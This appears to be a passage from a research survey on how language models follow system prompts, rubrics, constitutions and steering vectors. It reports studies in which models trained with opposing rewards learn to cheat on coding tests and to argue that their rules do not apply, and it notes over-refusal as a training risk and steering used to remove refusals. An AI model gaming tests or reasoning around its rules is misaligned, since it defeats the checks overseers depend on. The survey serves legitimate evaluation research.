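In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how six models from 2024 handled conflicting instructions. They wrote 100 tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan, and six pairs of incompatible instructions, such as writing in English or French, in capitals or lowercase, and in at least ten sentences or fewer than five. They put one instruction in the system prompt and the other in the user's message with the task. They tried each pair both ways round, for a total of 1,200 prompts, and used a program to check the replies. The table shows how often each model followed an instruction when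 there was no conflicting one, and how often it followed the system prompt when there was.

| Model | No conflict | Conflict | Conflict, system prompt adds "You must always follow this constraint" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% |
| Llama 8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% |
| Llama 70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
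| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% |

Longer, more natural prompts gave similar results. Average obedience to the system prompt across all prompt versions ranged from 9.6% for Qwen to 45.8% for GPT-4o mini.

A model that always followed the same instruction from each pair, whether it came from the system prompt or the user, would follow the system prompt about half the time. Llama and Qwen scored far below half, so they favoured the user's message. One reason may be that the user's instruction always came last.

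The models seldom mentioned the conflict between the system prompt and the user's instructions. Llama 70B mentioned it most often, in 20.3% of its replies, but even then it followed the user more often than the system prompt (37.7% against 30.7%). GPT-4o mentioned the conflict in 12% of its replies and followed the user in under 1% of those. Geng and colleagues attribute this to OpenAI's training on the instruction hierarchy.

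An instruction that a model doesn't follow can still be available inside it, as Balp-Straffon and colleagues' steering experiment suggested. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran these conflicts while strengthening the stored activations of the system instruction and weakening those of the user instruction. Llama 8B's compliance with the system prompt rose from 6.8% to 83.5%. Part of that gain must come from weakening the user instruction, but the model was clearly able to follow the system instruction.

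### Authority, expertise and consensus

In another experiment, Geng and colleagues put both instructions in the user's message and attributed each to a different source. The pairs of sources were a CEO and an intern, a paper in *Nature* and a personal blog, and a large majority and a minority. They scored the models with the priority adherence ratio, R₁/(R₁ + R₂), where R₁ is the share of replies that follow only the higher-ranking instruction and R₂ is the share that follow only the lower-ranking one.

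| Model | System prompt over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that the social hierarchies found in pretraining text influence models more than the system and user roles that developers add later. But their comparison exaggerates the difference. For the social sources, the researchers varied the order of the instructions and which source gave each one, so a model that ignored the sources would score about 50%. In the system-prompt test, a model that always followed the last instruction would score 0%. Qwen's 54% for the CEO therefore shows almost no effect, and Claude's 32% suggests that it leaned slightly towards the intern. The evidence is better for consensus,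 which moved all three models in the expected direction, and for GPT-4o mini, which responded to every kind of source.

### Newer models in conflicts

Newer models generally obey the system prompt more often. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on rules about format, permitted topics, confidential information and tool use. Average compliance was 84.6% when the user's request conflicted with the system prompt, though the tests differ too much from Geng and colleagues' for a direct comparison with GPT-4o's 47%. When text returned by a tool conflicted with what the user wanted, average compliance was 69.6%. The models' overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%, so an operator can't assume a particular model has learned the hierarchy.

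Balp-Straffon and colleagues found similar variety among their eight models. Some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and in others the role made no difference. Within the Gemma 4 family, the system prompt had more influence in larger models.

Training on conflicts can improve a model that already does fairly well. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on such conflicts to raise GPT-5 Mini's average from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests. They warn that a model can instead learn to refuse too many requests, which is a form of over-conditioning. They also warn that an apparent hierarchy failure may just be a failure to carry out the instruction. A conflict test therefore needs a no-conflict column like the one in the first table.

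### Fading over a conversation

The conflict tests so far used a single message from the user. Kariyappa and Suh gave Gemma 4 31B a system prompt that included "Only respond in English" and ended the conversation by asking it to rewrite its previous reply in French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time when one exchange came before that request, and never when eight did. When they asked the same model whether the request conflicted with a higher-ranking instruction, it answered correctly almost every time. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) likewise describes models that can restate their constraints and still break them.

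Kariyappa and Suh inserted zero, four or eight harmless exchanges into 541 conflicts over formatting and 1,860 over safety, then read three models' written reasoning to find where the models first went wrong. A model could overlook the system instruction, notice it but rank it wrongly, or reason correctly and then write a reply that broke the rule, as in the case of the access code.

In the formatting conflicts, longer conversations made Gemma and Qwen3.6-35B overlook the instruction more often. In the safety conflicts, Qwen mostly ranked the instructions wrongly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly reasoned correctly and then wrote the wrong reply. A reminder of the system prompt might help a model that overlooks it, but is less likely to help one that has already reasoned correctly.

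When asked only to detect formatting conflicts, the newer models Gemma 4 31B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 each caught at least 98% of them. Having the models check and revise their own drafts cut formatting violations by 81% to 99%, although Claude also raised false alarms on 13.9% of harmless requests.

### Why the influence fades

A common explanation is that the system prompt receives less attention as the conversation gets longer. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 200-token system prompt would get 10% of it in a 2,000-token conversation and 1% in a 20,000-token one. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites this hypothesis and evidence that models drift from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. User profiles also lose influence when a long conversation follows them.

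Distance can't be the whole explanation, however. Mu and colleagues tried to distract models from their system prompts with 5, 10 or 20 worked examples of an unrelated task, such as translation. Half the tests presented each example as a separate exchange between user and assistant, and the other half put them all in a single user message. Adding examples made the test harder only when they were separate exchanges, even though the amount of text was similar. Separate exchanges look like a record of the assistant doing a task other than the one in the system prompt, and the model may continue that pattern. They also tried directly increasing the models' attention to the system prompt, but this helped little.

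*IHDec* (2026) reports a similar effect. Obedience fell most when the user had contradicted the system prompt twice, and the paper links this to earlier replies in the user's preferred format. Earlier replies may also have contributed to Kariyappa and Suh's formatting results, because the replies they inserted came from an ordinary chat dataset and presumably didn't follow rules such as writing only in capitals.

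*DIAL* (2026) tests a method that steers the model's activations at every token, so its condition never gets farther from the text being generated. The effect still weakened over ten turns, and the overall score was 0.75 at the tenth. A version trained on long contexts stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout.

Adherence to a system prompt doesn't necessarily fall to zero. In *Models Recall What They Violate*, adherence under pressure levelled off after the second turn. A developer should therefore test several conversation lengths, and compare histories that follow the system prompt with those that break it.

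### Missing some of many rules

Even in a short conversation without conflicts, a model may fail to apply every rule in its system prompt. Mu and colleagues took the system prompt of a real adventure game, added between 1 and 20 rules of the form "if this happens, write that", and sent messages that triggered them. All five models they tested followed a few rules reasonably well, but their pass rates approached zero as the number of rules grew. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, held up better than GPT-4o. Real system prompts from two public collections contained 5.1 checkable rules on average.

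A falling pass rate doesn't by itself show that additional rules make a model forget earlier ones. If a model follows each rule 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will follow all of 5 rules 59% of the time and all of 20 rules only 12% of the time. To separate these effects, a tester should report two scores:

all-rules score = 1 if the reply satisfies every rule, otherwise 0

per-rule score = rules satisfied / rules given

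*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on maths problems with one, two or three constraints. With more constraints, the models followed all of them less often, but the share of individual constraints they followed stayed level or rose.

### Rewards that check only the answer

Reinforcement learning for maths usually rewards only a correct final answer. Suppose a model is right 71% of the time when it ignores a formatting rule and 64% of the time when it follows the rule. Training on problems with that rule would teach the model to ignore it, because ignoring it earns an average reward of 0.71 rather than 0.64. A drop of this size is realistic, since Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 71% to 64% when Fu and colleagues added constraints to its problems. But ordinary maths problems seldom come with such rules, so training on them gives a model no practice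 in following rules, and any change in how well it does so is a side effect.

Fu and colleagues built MathIF, a test of 420 maths problems with constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit, a required language or a ban on commas. Of the 23 reasoning models tested, the best satisfied every constraint in only 50.71% of its replies.

| Training | All constraints satisfied | Maths accuracy |
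|---|---|---|
| None | 15.95% | 13.59% |
| Imitating another model's worked solutions | 7.86% | 23.10% |
| Reinforcement learning on answers | 10.48% | 28.39% |
| Same, with a small reward for marking off the reasoning | 14.52% | 24.80% |

Rewarding only the answer lowered obedience, but training by imitation lowered it more, so the reward can't be the only cause. The small extra reward was unrelated to the constraints in the test, and it didn't help two versions of the model specialised for maths.

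The length of a model's reasoning also affects how well it follows instructions. Fu and colleagues trained a smaller model under different length limits, with the same reward based on answers alone. Its obedience was 17.14% before training, 19.05% after training with a 1,000-token limit and 14.29% with an 8,000-token limit. Repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's obedience from 43.81% to 59.29%, but lowered its accuracy from 70% to 63.81%. Long reasoning may therefore weaken an instruction's effect, much as a long conversation does.

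Later tests suggest that answer-only training often doesn't change how well models follow instructions on average. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base either on maths answers or on following constraints. They tested the resulting models on MathIF and *ReasonIF* (2025). ReasonIF checks whether models follow instructions about the reasoning itself, and no open model had reached 25% on it.

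| Training | MathIF constraints satisfied | ReasonIF constraints satisfied | MathIF, correct and satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 23.9% | 9.4% |
| Maths answers | 25.3% | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Following constraints | 43.1% | 39.1% | 14.8% |

Maths training raised the average success rate on IFEval, a general test of checkable instructions, by 6.5 percentage points, but lowered the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts by 9.8 points. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only successes that the model produces, so later training in obedience may have successes to reinforce on fewer prompts. Wei and colleagues trained only once in each setting, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

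All these tests put the instruction in the user's message. Mu and colleagues found that models that follow rules well there don't always follow the same rules well in a system prompt, so the figures are only indirect evidence about system prompts.

### Rewarding obedience

*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) includes the constraints in the reward. Its 22,000 training instructions had an average of 6.2 constraints each. A program checked length, format and keywords, a reasoning model judged matters such as style, and the reward was the average of the two scores. The same reply can therefore earn different rewards under different instructions, which the answer-only reward does not allow.

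Peng and colleagues trained only on single exchanges in English, but their models also became better at following system prompts. On SysBench, which tests this ability, one model rose from 16.9% to 26.5% and another from 33.2% to 54.7%, both still well below GPT-4o's 80.2%. Scores on general tests mostly held steady or improved. Wei and colleagues' constraint training did more harm, making correct solutions to hard maths problems rarer even over repeated attempts.

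Mu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,850 real system prompts, with user messages that either fitted or conflicted with them. They then trained it to prefer the better of two replies. In some pairs, the worse reply answered the same question but followed a different system prompt, so the model could tell which was better only by reading the prompt. The trained model beat GPT-4o mini on all their tests of system prompts. It also beat the much larger DeepSeek R1, whose chat template puts the system prompt before the conversation without marking it as one.

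### Prompts that never vary

Suppose a company fine-tunes a tutoring model on thousands of hints, always with the same system prompt. The model could learn to give hints always or only when that prompt is present, because both rules fit every training example. If it learns the second rule, it may stop giving hints when the company changes the prompt.

*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* shows that system prompts can lose their effect. Inoculation prompting is a way to train on data that contains an unwanted trait. During training, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the trait, then removes the instruction when the model is in use. The developer hopes the model will link the trait to the instruction, and that everything else it learns will apply with or without the instruction.

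Researchers trained Qwen2.5 on replies that were both French and playful, with a fixed instruction to be playful. When tested without that instruction, the model was less playful, as intended, but it also used less French. In five of the seven setups, training with an unrelated prompt, such as a fact about honey, also suppressed at least one trait once the prompt was removed. The model had tied what it learned to the presence of the text, which the researchers call conditionalization.

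Rewording the instruction in thousands of ways brought back most of the French but only a little of the playfulness. In most other setups, rewording brought back more of the unwanted trait as well. The main effect also had exceptions. When the researchers taught a model to write in Spanish and in capitals, irrelevant prompts made both traits more common on new kinds of request. Each result comes from a single training run on a fairly small model, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

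A trigger can be smaller than a whole prompt. The researchers report that even after training with varied system prompts, a model's behaviour can depend on the markers that surround a system prompt, and can change when there is no system prompt. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes similar accidents in released models. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 said no, then gave 13 as the correct answer. The paper suggests that some feature of the wording had triggered a habit of contradicting the user.

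A test that removes the system prompt can make a model seem to follow instructions when it has only learned to associate the prompt with a behavior. If the company deletes the tutor's fixed prompt and the tutor stops giving hints, the prompt appears to work, even if any other familiar text would have had the same effect. A better test compares the original prompt with a paraphrase, an unrelated prompt and a similarly worded prompt that asks for full solutions. A tutor that follows its prompt's instructions should give hints under the paraphrase and full solutions under the last prompt.

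## Reward models and judges that disregard prompts, rubrics and constitutions

Developers use scorers (reward models or judges) to supply rewards and to choose training data. If a scorer ignores a condition, a model trained on its scores isn't rewarded for following that condition. The same problem affects a training set built by keeping the higher-scoring of two replies. If the scorer always gives the tutor's full solutions higher scores than its hints, the set will contain mostly solutions.

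A scorer's main input is the response, and the condition is the standard the response has to meet, which may be the user's question, a rubric or a constitution.

### Scoring without the question

Reward models usually train on pairs of responses to the same question. If people tended to prefer the longer or more neatly formatted response, a model can often pick the preferred response without using the question. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) altered surface features such as formatting and tone in preferred responses while trying to keep the content the same. This shifted a reward model's scores and sometimes reversed its preference. But a reward model can favour long responses and still score them partly on whether they answer the question, so testing whether it uses the question requires changing the question.

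*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested how much reward models rely on the question when they score maths solutions. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, a reward model scored them, and the researchers measured how often the top-scoring solution was correct. They then repeated the scoring with the question deleted, and again with it replaced by a question from a different problem. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks, with 16 solutions per problem from the Qwen solver and 8 from the Llama solver.

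| Solver and scorer | No scorer | Right question | No question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, Skywork 1.5B | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Qwen 7B, Skywork 7B | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama 1B, Llama 8B scoring whole solutions | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama 1B, Llama 8B scoring each step | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

Deleting the question made little difference. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, and that other researchers have overstated how much the models understand the problem. The last column complicates this conclusion. A scorer that ignored the question would do equally well with any question, but both Llama scorers did slightly worse than no scorer at all when given the wrong one. In the smaller Skywork model, changing only the numbers in the question affected the scores more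 than deleting the question did.

These scorers evidently used the question but largely didn't need it. A likely reason is that a worked solution usually repeats the problem's numbers and shows what the problem asks for. Every candidate was also an attempt at the right problem, so the scorers never had to reject a correct solution to a different one.

### The mismatched-prompt test

A mismatched-prompt test is a replacement test for scorers, in which the tester scores one response with its own prompt and with several others.

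Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, ran this test on six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using four random wrong prompts for each response. Responses scored highest with their own prompt 88% to 99% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, so all six models use the prompt. A random wrong prompt lowered the average score by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations. Prompts for a related task, which are harder to tell from the right one, lowered it by 1.1 to 2.6 standard deviations.

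Two scorers can have similar accuracy but differ in how much they use the prompt. The researchers trained one small model on people's ratings and another only on which response in each pair was better, coded as 1 and 0. Both picked the better response in about 75% of held-out pairs. But pairing responses with the wrong prompt lowered the first model's scores by 2.76 standard deviations and the second's by 1.95.

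Comparisons within a prompt also miss another part of the prompt's effect. Write r(x,y) for the score of response y to prompt x, and add any number c(x) that depends on the prompt alone:

r′(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)

The two scorers rank the responses to each prompt identically, so a benchmark that only compares responses to the same prompt can't distinguish them. The usual training loss can't either, because it depends only on score differences within a pair. But the scorers can select different responses when a developer keeps the highest-scoring 30% across all prompts, because c(x) can move a prompt's responses into or out of the selection.

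To test this, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained one scorer on full ratings and another only on rating differences within each prompt. The first chose responses that people had rated 0.118 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 4, than the second did, although its accuracy within prompts was slightly lower (75.3% against 76.1%). A large drop under wrong prompts doesn't guarantee good selections either, since the scorer with the largest drop of the nine tested was not the best at selecting helpful responses.

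### Training a reward model to favour relevant responses

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to strengthen the prompt's influence during training. They reasoned that a response that addresses a prompt should contain enough information to recover the prompt.

1. They collected 20,000 prompts with four responses each, three of them from different language models. The four share a subject but differ in style.
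2. They trained a decoder to predict a numerical representation of the prompt from a representation of the response.
3. For each response in the reward model's training data, they computed the decoder's squared error, s. A low error suggests that the response is relevant to the prompt.
4. They trained the reward model on pairs of chosen and rejected responses with the loss

loss = −log σ((r_c − r_r) + k(s_c − s_r))

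Here r_c and r_r are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, s_c and s_r are their decoder errors, k sets the strength of the new term, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). When the reward model scores both responses equally, the gradient on the difference between the scores has magnitude 0.5 without the new term. The magnitude rises to 0.73 if the chosen response is more relevant and the new term equals −1, and falls to 0.27 if the chosen response is less relevant and the term equals +1. Training therefore gives more weight to pairs in which people chose the more relevant response.

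The new method raised a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 83.2% to 86.8%. A rival method that adds specially constructed training pairs reached 85.9%. With a 2-billion-parameter model, the rival method scored higher, at 75.5% to 74.5%. The new method lowered accuracy on safety questions at both sizes, from 89.7% to 88.2% in the larger model. Lu and colleagues note that the decoder can rate a proper refusal of a harmful request as irrelevant, so they switched the new term off for extreme cases.

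A more direct test compared two long rewrites of the same response, one of which drifted slightly off the subject. The ordinary 9-billion-parameter reward model preferred the relevant version 50.0% of the time, no better than chance, while the new model preferred it 64.2% of the time. The ordinary model's failure doesn't contradict the results in *Poolwise*, because slight drift is harder to notice than a mismatch between a response and a random prompt. Lu and colleagues did not rescore responses under other prompts, so the gain on RewardBench is only indirect evidence that the new model uses the prompt more.

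### Judges that follow a rubric only partly

A judge reads its rubric as text, so a tester can change the rubric without retraining the judge. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the numbering of the scale but kept the meaning of each level. If the original rubric defined 5 as "Excellent", the new one defined 1 as "Excellent". They then converted each reversed score s back to the original scale as 6 − s. After this conversion, a judge that follows the definitions should have the same score under both rubrics.

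Judges also vary from run to run, so the researchers ran the original rubric twice and measured

deficit = agreement between the two original runs − agreement between the original and reversed runs

The table gives results for four judges on SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries.

| Judge | Two original runs agree | Original and reversed agree |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90.1% | 65.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 80.8% |
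| gpt-oss-120B | 78.2% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% |

Gemma's deficit was about four times as large as GPT-5.4's, but without the second original run, the two would have looked almost equally faithful to the rubric. The deficit was positive in 34 of the 35 combinations of seven judges and five benchmarks, and more than 2 percentage points in 30. Larger models were not consistently better, since the 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 had larger deficits than the 27-billion-parameter version on four of the five benchmarks.

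These judges mostly followed the new definitions, though the usual numbering still influenced their scores. Kim and colleagues also averaged each original score with the converted score from the reversed scale. If a judge had written the same number on both scales, every average would be 3 and would carry no information about quality. Instead, the averages agreed with human ratings slightly better than the original scores did in 13 of 14 cases. Averaging reduces the influence of the usual numbering but requires twice as many judgments.

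### When judges depend on the rubric

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found that judges can depend heavily on one part of a rubric. Six judges (two models, each at three levels of reasoning effort) graded answers to open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. For 12 of the questions, Lin then removed the rubric in two stages. Lin measured reliability by the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers rather than from the judges. It is 1 if the judges are interchangeable.

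Reliability was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with the criteria and level descriptions removed but the official answer kept. Removing the official answer as well cut reliability to 0.628 and raised scores by 7.4% of full marks, so the judges had clearly been using that answer.

It's less clear whether the models had been using the criteria. They may have ignored the criteria, or the criteria may have added nothing to the official answer. Removing the criteria can't distinguish between these explanations. A better test would include a criterion that the official answer doesn't reveal, such as a mark for naming the method, and then change that criterion.

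The effect of removing the official answer also depended on what the judges could work out themselves. On a maths question, their scores still separated good answers from bad ones as well as before. On questions they could check only against the official answer, the spread in scores between answers shrank to about a third. Reasoning effort had made almost no difference to the scores under the full rubric, but it began to affect them once the official answer was removed.

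Both studies can be right because they changed different things. Lin removed information about what a good answer contains. Kim and colleagues kept that information and changed only how the judge had to report its verdict. A judge can rely on an official answer to decide how good a response is and still tend to pick a high number when it reports that the response is good.

For six of Kim and colleagues' seven judges, reversal did the least damage on SummEval when they scored factual consistency, which they could check against the source article. It did the most damage when they scored coherence or relevance, where judges have to supply more of the standard themselves. Kim and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis, since it doesn't account for the results on every criterion. GPT-5.4, for example, had its largest deficit on consistency.

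Neither experiment shows that a judge would follow a rubric that conflicts with its default judgments. Testing this requires a rubric that changes which response should win, like the altered policies that Alloula and colleagues gave to safety judges.

### Constitutions at run time and in training

A constitution can affect a model at run time or during training. If it is in the prompt at run time, a tester can delete or replace it like any system prompt. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced, the constitution can instead be used only to make training data. A judge might use a principle such as "Choose the response that is least aggressive" to pick one of two responses. Another model then learns from those choices without the principle in its prompt. Changing that model's prompt can't show whether the constitution influenced it, so a tester has to compare models that had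 different training.

In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison. They fine-tuned two copies of a Llama model on 11,230 conversations about avoiding harm. The choices between responses were based on 58 of Anthropic's principles for one copy, and for the other on 15 of those 58, picked by a statistical method that removes redundant principles. For each of the 58 principles, a separate Llama model chose between a trained copy's response and the original model's. The table also gives scores on three safety benchmarks, one of which uses jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training).

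| Test | Original model | 58 principles | 15 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred over the original, averaged over the 58 principles | (50% is even) | 45.5% | 45.9% |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
| Resistance to misuse | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| Exaggerated caution (lower is better) | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |

Both copies became safer, and the 15 principles worked about as well as the 58. But on average, the judge rated the original model slightly higher than either copy at following the principles. Better safety scores are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned its constitution.

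The scores for individual principles show the same pattern. The copy trained on 15 principles beat the original 63.3% of the time on caution about medical advice, which was not one of the 15, but only 21.0% of the time on ethical sensitivity, which was. The copy trained on all 58 scored almost the same, at 62.0% and 23.3%. Whether a principle was in the constitution seems to have mattered less than whether training on harmless conversations happened to favour it. The judge was itself a small model, so its verdicts on any one principle may be unreliable.

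Kyrychenko and colleagues also compared positive principles, which describe what to choose ("most reliable"), with negative ones, which describe what to avoid ("least unreliable"). When a Llama judge used principles to choose between responses, the odds that it would agree with people's choices were 27% higher with positive wording. The pattern reversed after training. Eight of the ten principles that the 58-principle copy followed best were negative, and eight of the ten it followed worst were positive.

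They suggest that models follow specific prohibitions more easily than abstract ideals. But the best-followed and worst-followed principles also tended to differ in subject. Many of the best-followed concerned caution and cultural sensitivity, while many of the worst-followed concerned rights and the good of humanity. Training on the same principles in both wordings would show how much the wording matters.

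### Later training that rewards breaking the rules

A model may learn a constitution and later lose what it learned. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), Khursheed, Morris and Roger trained gpt-oss-20b on documents about a constitution, then on answers that followed it, and finally with rewards from a judge that checked for compliance. The constitution had rules about avoiding harm, being honest and not gaming evaluations. It also included preferences for certain cheeses and for America, which the original model lacked. After training, the models almost always chose the listed cheeses and American companies, so they had learned at least those preferences.

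The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward models for breaking the rules. In one experiment, they rewarded answers to disguised harmful requests. After 60 training steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of new disguised requests and the constitution-trained models to 60%. By 120 steps, the rates were about the same. When the judge also scored some of the other prompts against the constitution during this training, the rate after 120 steps was 65%.

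The delay may have had little to do with the rule against harm, because a model whose constitution left that rule out learned the bad behaviour about as slowly. In a second experiment, the constitution-trained models again learned to cheat, this time on the tests in coding tasks. On single-turn writing tasks unlike the coding tasks, they still cheated less often than the original model.

Khursheed and colleagues also varied the reasons for the rules. One constitution gave no reasons, another said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third justified the other rules by their benefit to America. When asked about their choices, models trained on the last two gave their constitution's reasons. Yet the type of reason made little difference to how well the rules survived the opposing training. All three kinds of model had similar rates of harmful answers afterwards,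 and the two kinds that the researchers trained on the coding tasks both learned to cheat.

Putting the constitution back in the prompt did not restore the refusals. The rules still affected the models' reasoning, but the rewards had more influence on their answers. In 92% of the constitution-trained models' harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model after the same training.

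### Swapping the constitution

A developer can test whether a constitution's content matters by training two copies of a model in the same way on constitutions with opposing rules, then testing both copies against both constitutions. For example, one copy might learn to prefer six American cheeses and the other six European ones. If the content matters, each copy will follow its own constitution better than the other copy does. If the copies behave alike, the training taught general habits that either constitution would have produced. Safety scores can't replace this test because they could improve in either case.

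Neither study used opposing constitutions in its main experiments. Kyrychenko and colleagues' 15 principles were a subset of the 58, and Khursheed and colleagues' three constitutions had the same rules. The preference for certain cheeses comes closest to such a test, because general safety training is unlikely to produce it. There is no equally clear evidence for the rules on harm and honesty, which the original model already partly followed. Few developers would want to train a model on the opposite rules, but they could vary a detail, such as whether medical advice should come with a warning.

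## Steering vectors that fail or are resisted

The conditions discussed so far were text that a model reads or latent variables that it learned to use in training. An operator instead adds a steering vector directly to the activations, and most models were never trained to respond to one. If a tutoring model disregards a written instruction to give hints, its training is a plausible cause. But a weak response to a steering vector for hints is poor evidence that the model has learned to ignore the vector, because the vector may not represent hints at all, or the operator may have added it in the wrong layer or at the wrong strength.

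### How to make a steering vector

Contrastive activation addition, a common method, uses pairs of texts that differ only in the behaviour of interest. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives an example for short-sightedness. A question offers a choice between (A) 100 dollars after a week and (B) 10 dollars now. One copy of the text ends with B, the short-sighted answer, and the other ends with A.

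1. Run the model on both copies and record the activations in one layer at the answer's token.
2. Subtract the activations for A from those for B.
3. Average these differences over all N pairs to get the steering vector s:

s = (1/N) Σ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

4. When the model is in use, add the vector to the activations a in the same layer at every token it generates:

a′ = a + λs

Here xᵢ is a question, yᵢ⁺ and yᵢ⁻ are the answers with and without the behaviour, and λ sets the strength.

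Suppose activations consist of two numbers, and three pairs give the differences (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, 0). The steering vector is their average, (3, 0), and at strength 1 it changes an activation of (1, 2) to (4, 2). If the differences are (3, 0), (3, 0) and (−3, 0) instead, the vector is only (1, 0). Most of the signal has cancelled out, and the vector points the wrong way for the third pair.

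### Effects that vary and reverse

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested this method on Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about a different behaviour. They made each vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions. For each question, they measured how much steering raised the score of the answer showing the behaviour, relative to the score of the other answer.

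The average effect was positive, but the effect was negative for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. As with CXMI, opposite effects partly cancel out in the average, so a tester also needs the results for individual questions.

Two properties of the activations used to make the vector predicted how well it would work. One is directional agreement, the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the final vector. The other is how well the vector's direction separates the two kinds of answer. To measure this, Braun and colleagues projected the activations onto the line through the two groups' means and computed

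d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √(½(v⁺ + v⁻))

where m⁺ and m⁻ are the means of the projected values and v⁺ and v⁻ are their variances. Datasets with higher agreement and better separation had larger effects and fewer reversals.

Braun's thesis shows the cancellation directly. A typical difference was about twice as long as the final vector in the datasets that responded best to steering, and more than four times as long in those that responded worst. Relative to their average, the lengths of the differences varied by a similar amount across datasets, so the main problem was that the differences pointed in different directions.

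More data would not have helped much, since for most datasets a vector from 150 pairs was almost identical to one from 500 (cosine similarity above 0.95). Braun also tried seven ways of writing the training texts, including instructions and worked examples. None worked consistently better than the others, though the resulting vectors could be nearly unrelated, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07. For some behaviours there may be no single direction that works for every question. But the evidence is correlational and comes from one small model answering multiple-choice questions.

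Other work examines the vector itself for signs that steering will fail. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) proposes removing the parts of a vector that the model's behaviour is most sensitive to. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) finds that, for vectors taken from a sparse autoencoder's features, a feature's similarity to its neighbours helps predict how hard it is to steer with, though less so in deep layers.

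### The wrong layer or strength

A good steering vector can fail if it is applied at the wrong layer. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, predicts the right layer with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activations. A layer's score is the share of prompts for which this gives the correct next token. Billa suggests that steering will do almost nothing if every layer scores below 0.05, and will probably work if any layer scores above 0.1.

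In each of five models, a concept's highest score correlated with its largest steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91 across 24 pairs of concepts, such as Europe and Asia. Some of this correlation comes from concepts near zero on both measures. Among concepts that scored above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in two models and at least 0.84 in the other three.

Steering can fail because it is applied in the wrong layer. Many operators use the middle layer by default, which worked for removing refusals from a small Llama model but failed when Billa tried to make Gemma-2-2B say "Paris" where it would normally say "London". Steering in layer 13 of 26 changed nothing, but in layer 22 the model completed "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". A trained probe is a poor guide to which layer to steer, because Billa's probes classified the concepts with over 93% accuracy in every layer,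 including early ones where steering had no effect.

Billa also grouped the failed cases by measurements of their activations and found four types.

| Type of failure | Share of failures | Sign | Billa's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | 30–90% | The activation points away from the steering vector | Treat it as a gap in the model's knowledge |
| Looks like a success | 10–35% | The measurements match those of successes, and the correct token ranks second to fifth | Examine the full output probabilities |
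| Unstable | 10–27% | Small random changes to the activations have large effects on the output | Try neighbouring layers |
| Low engagement | About 10% | The activation barely registers the concept | None; the model is not processing the prompt |

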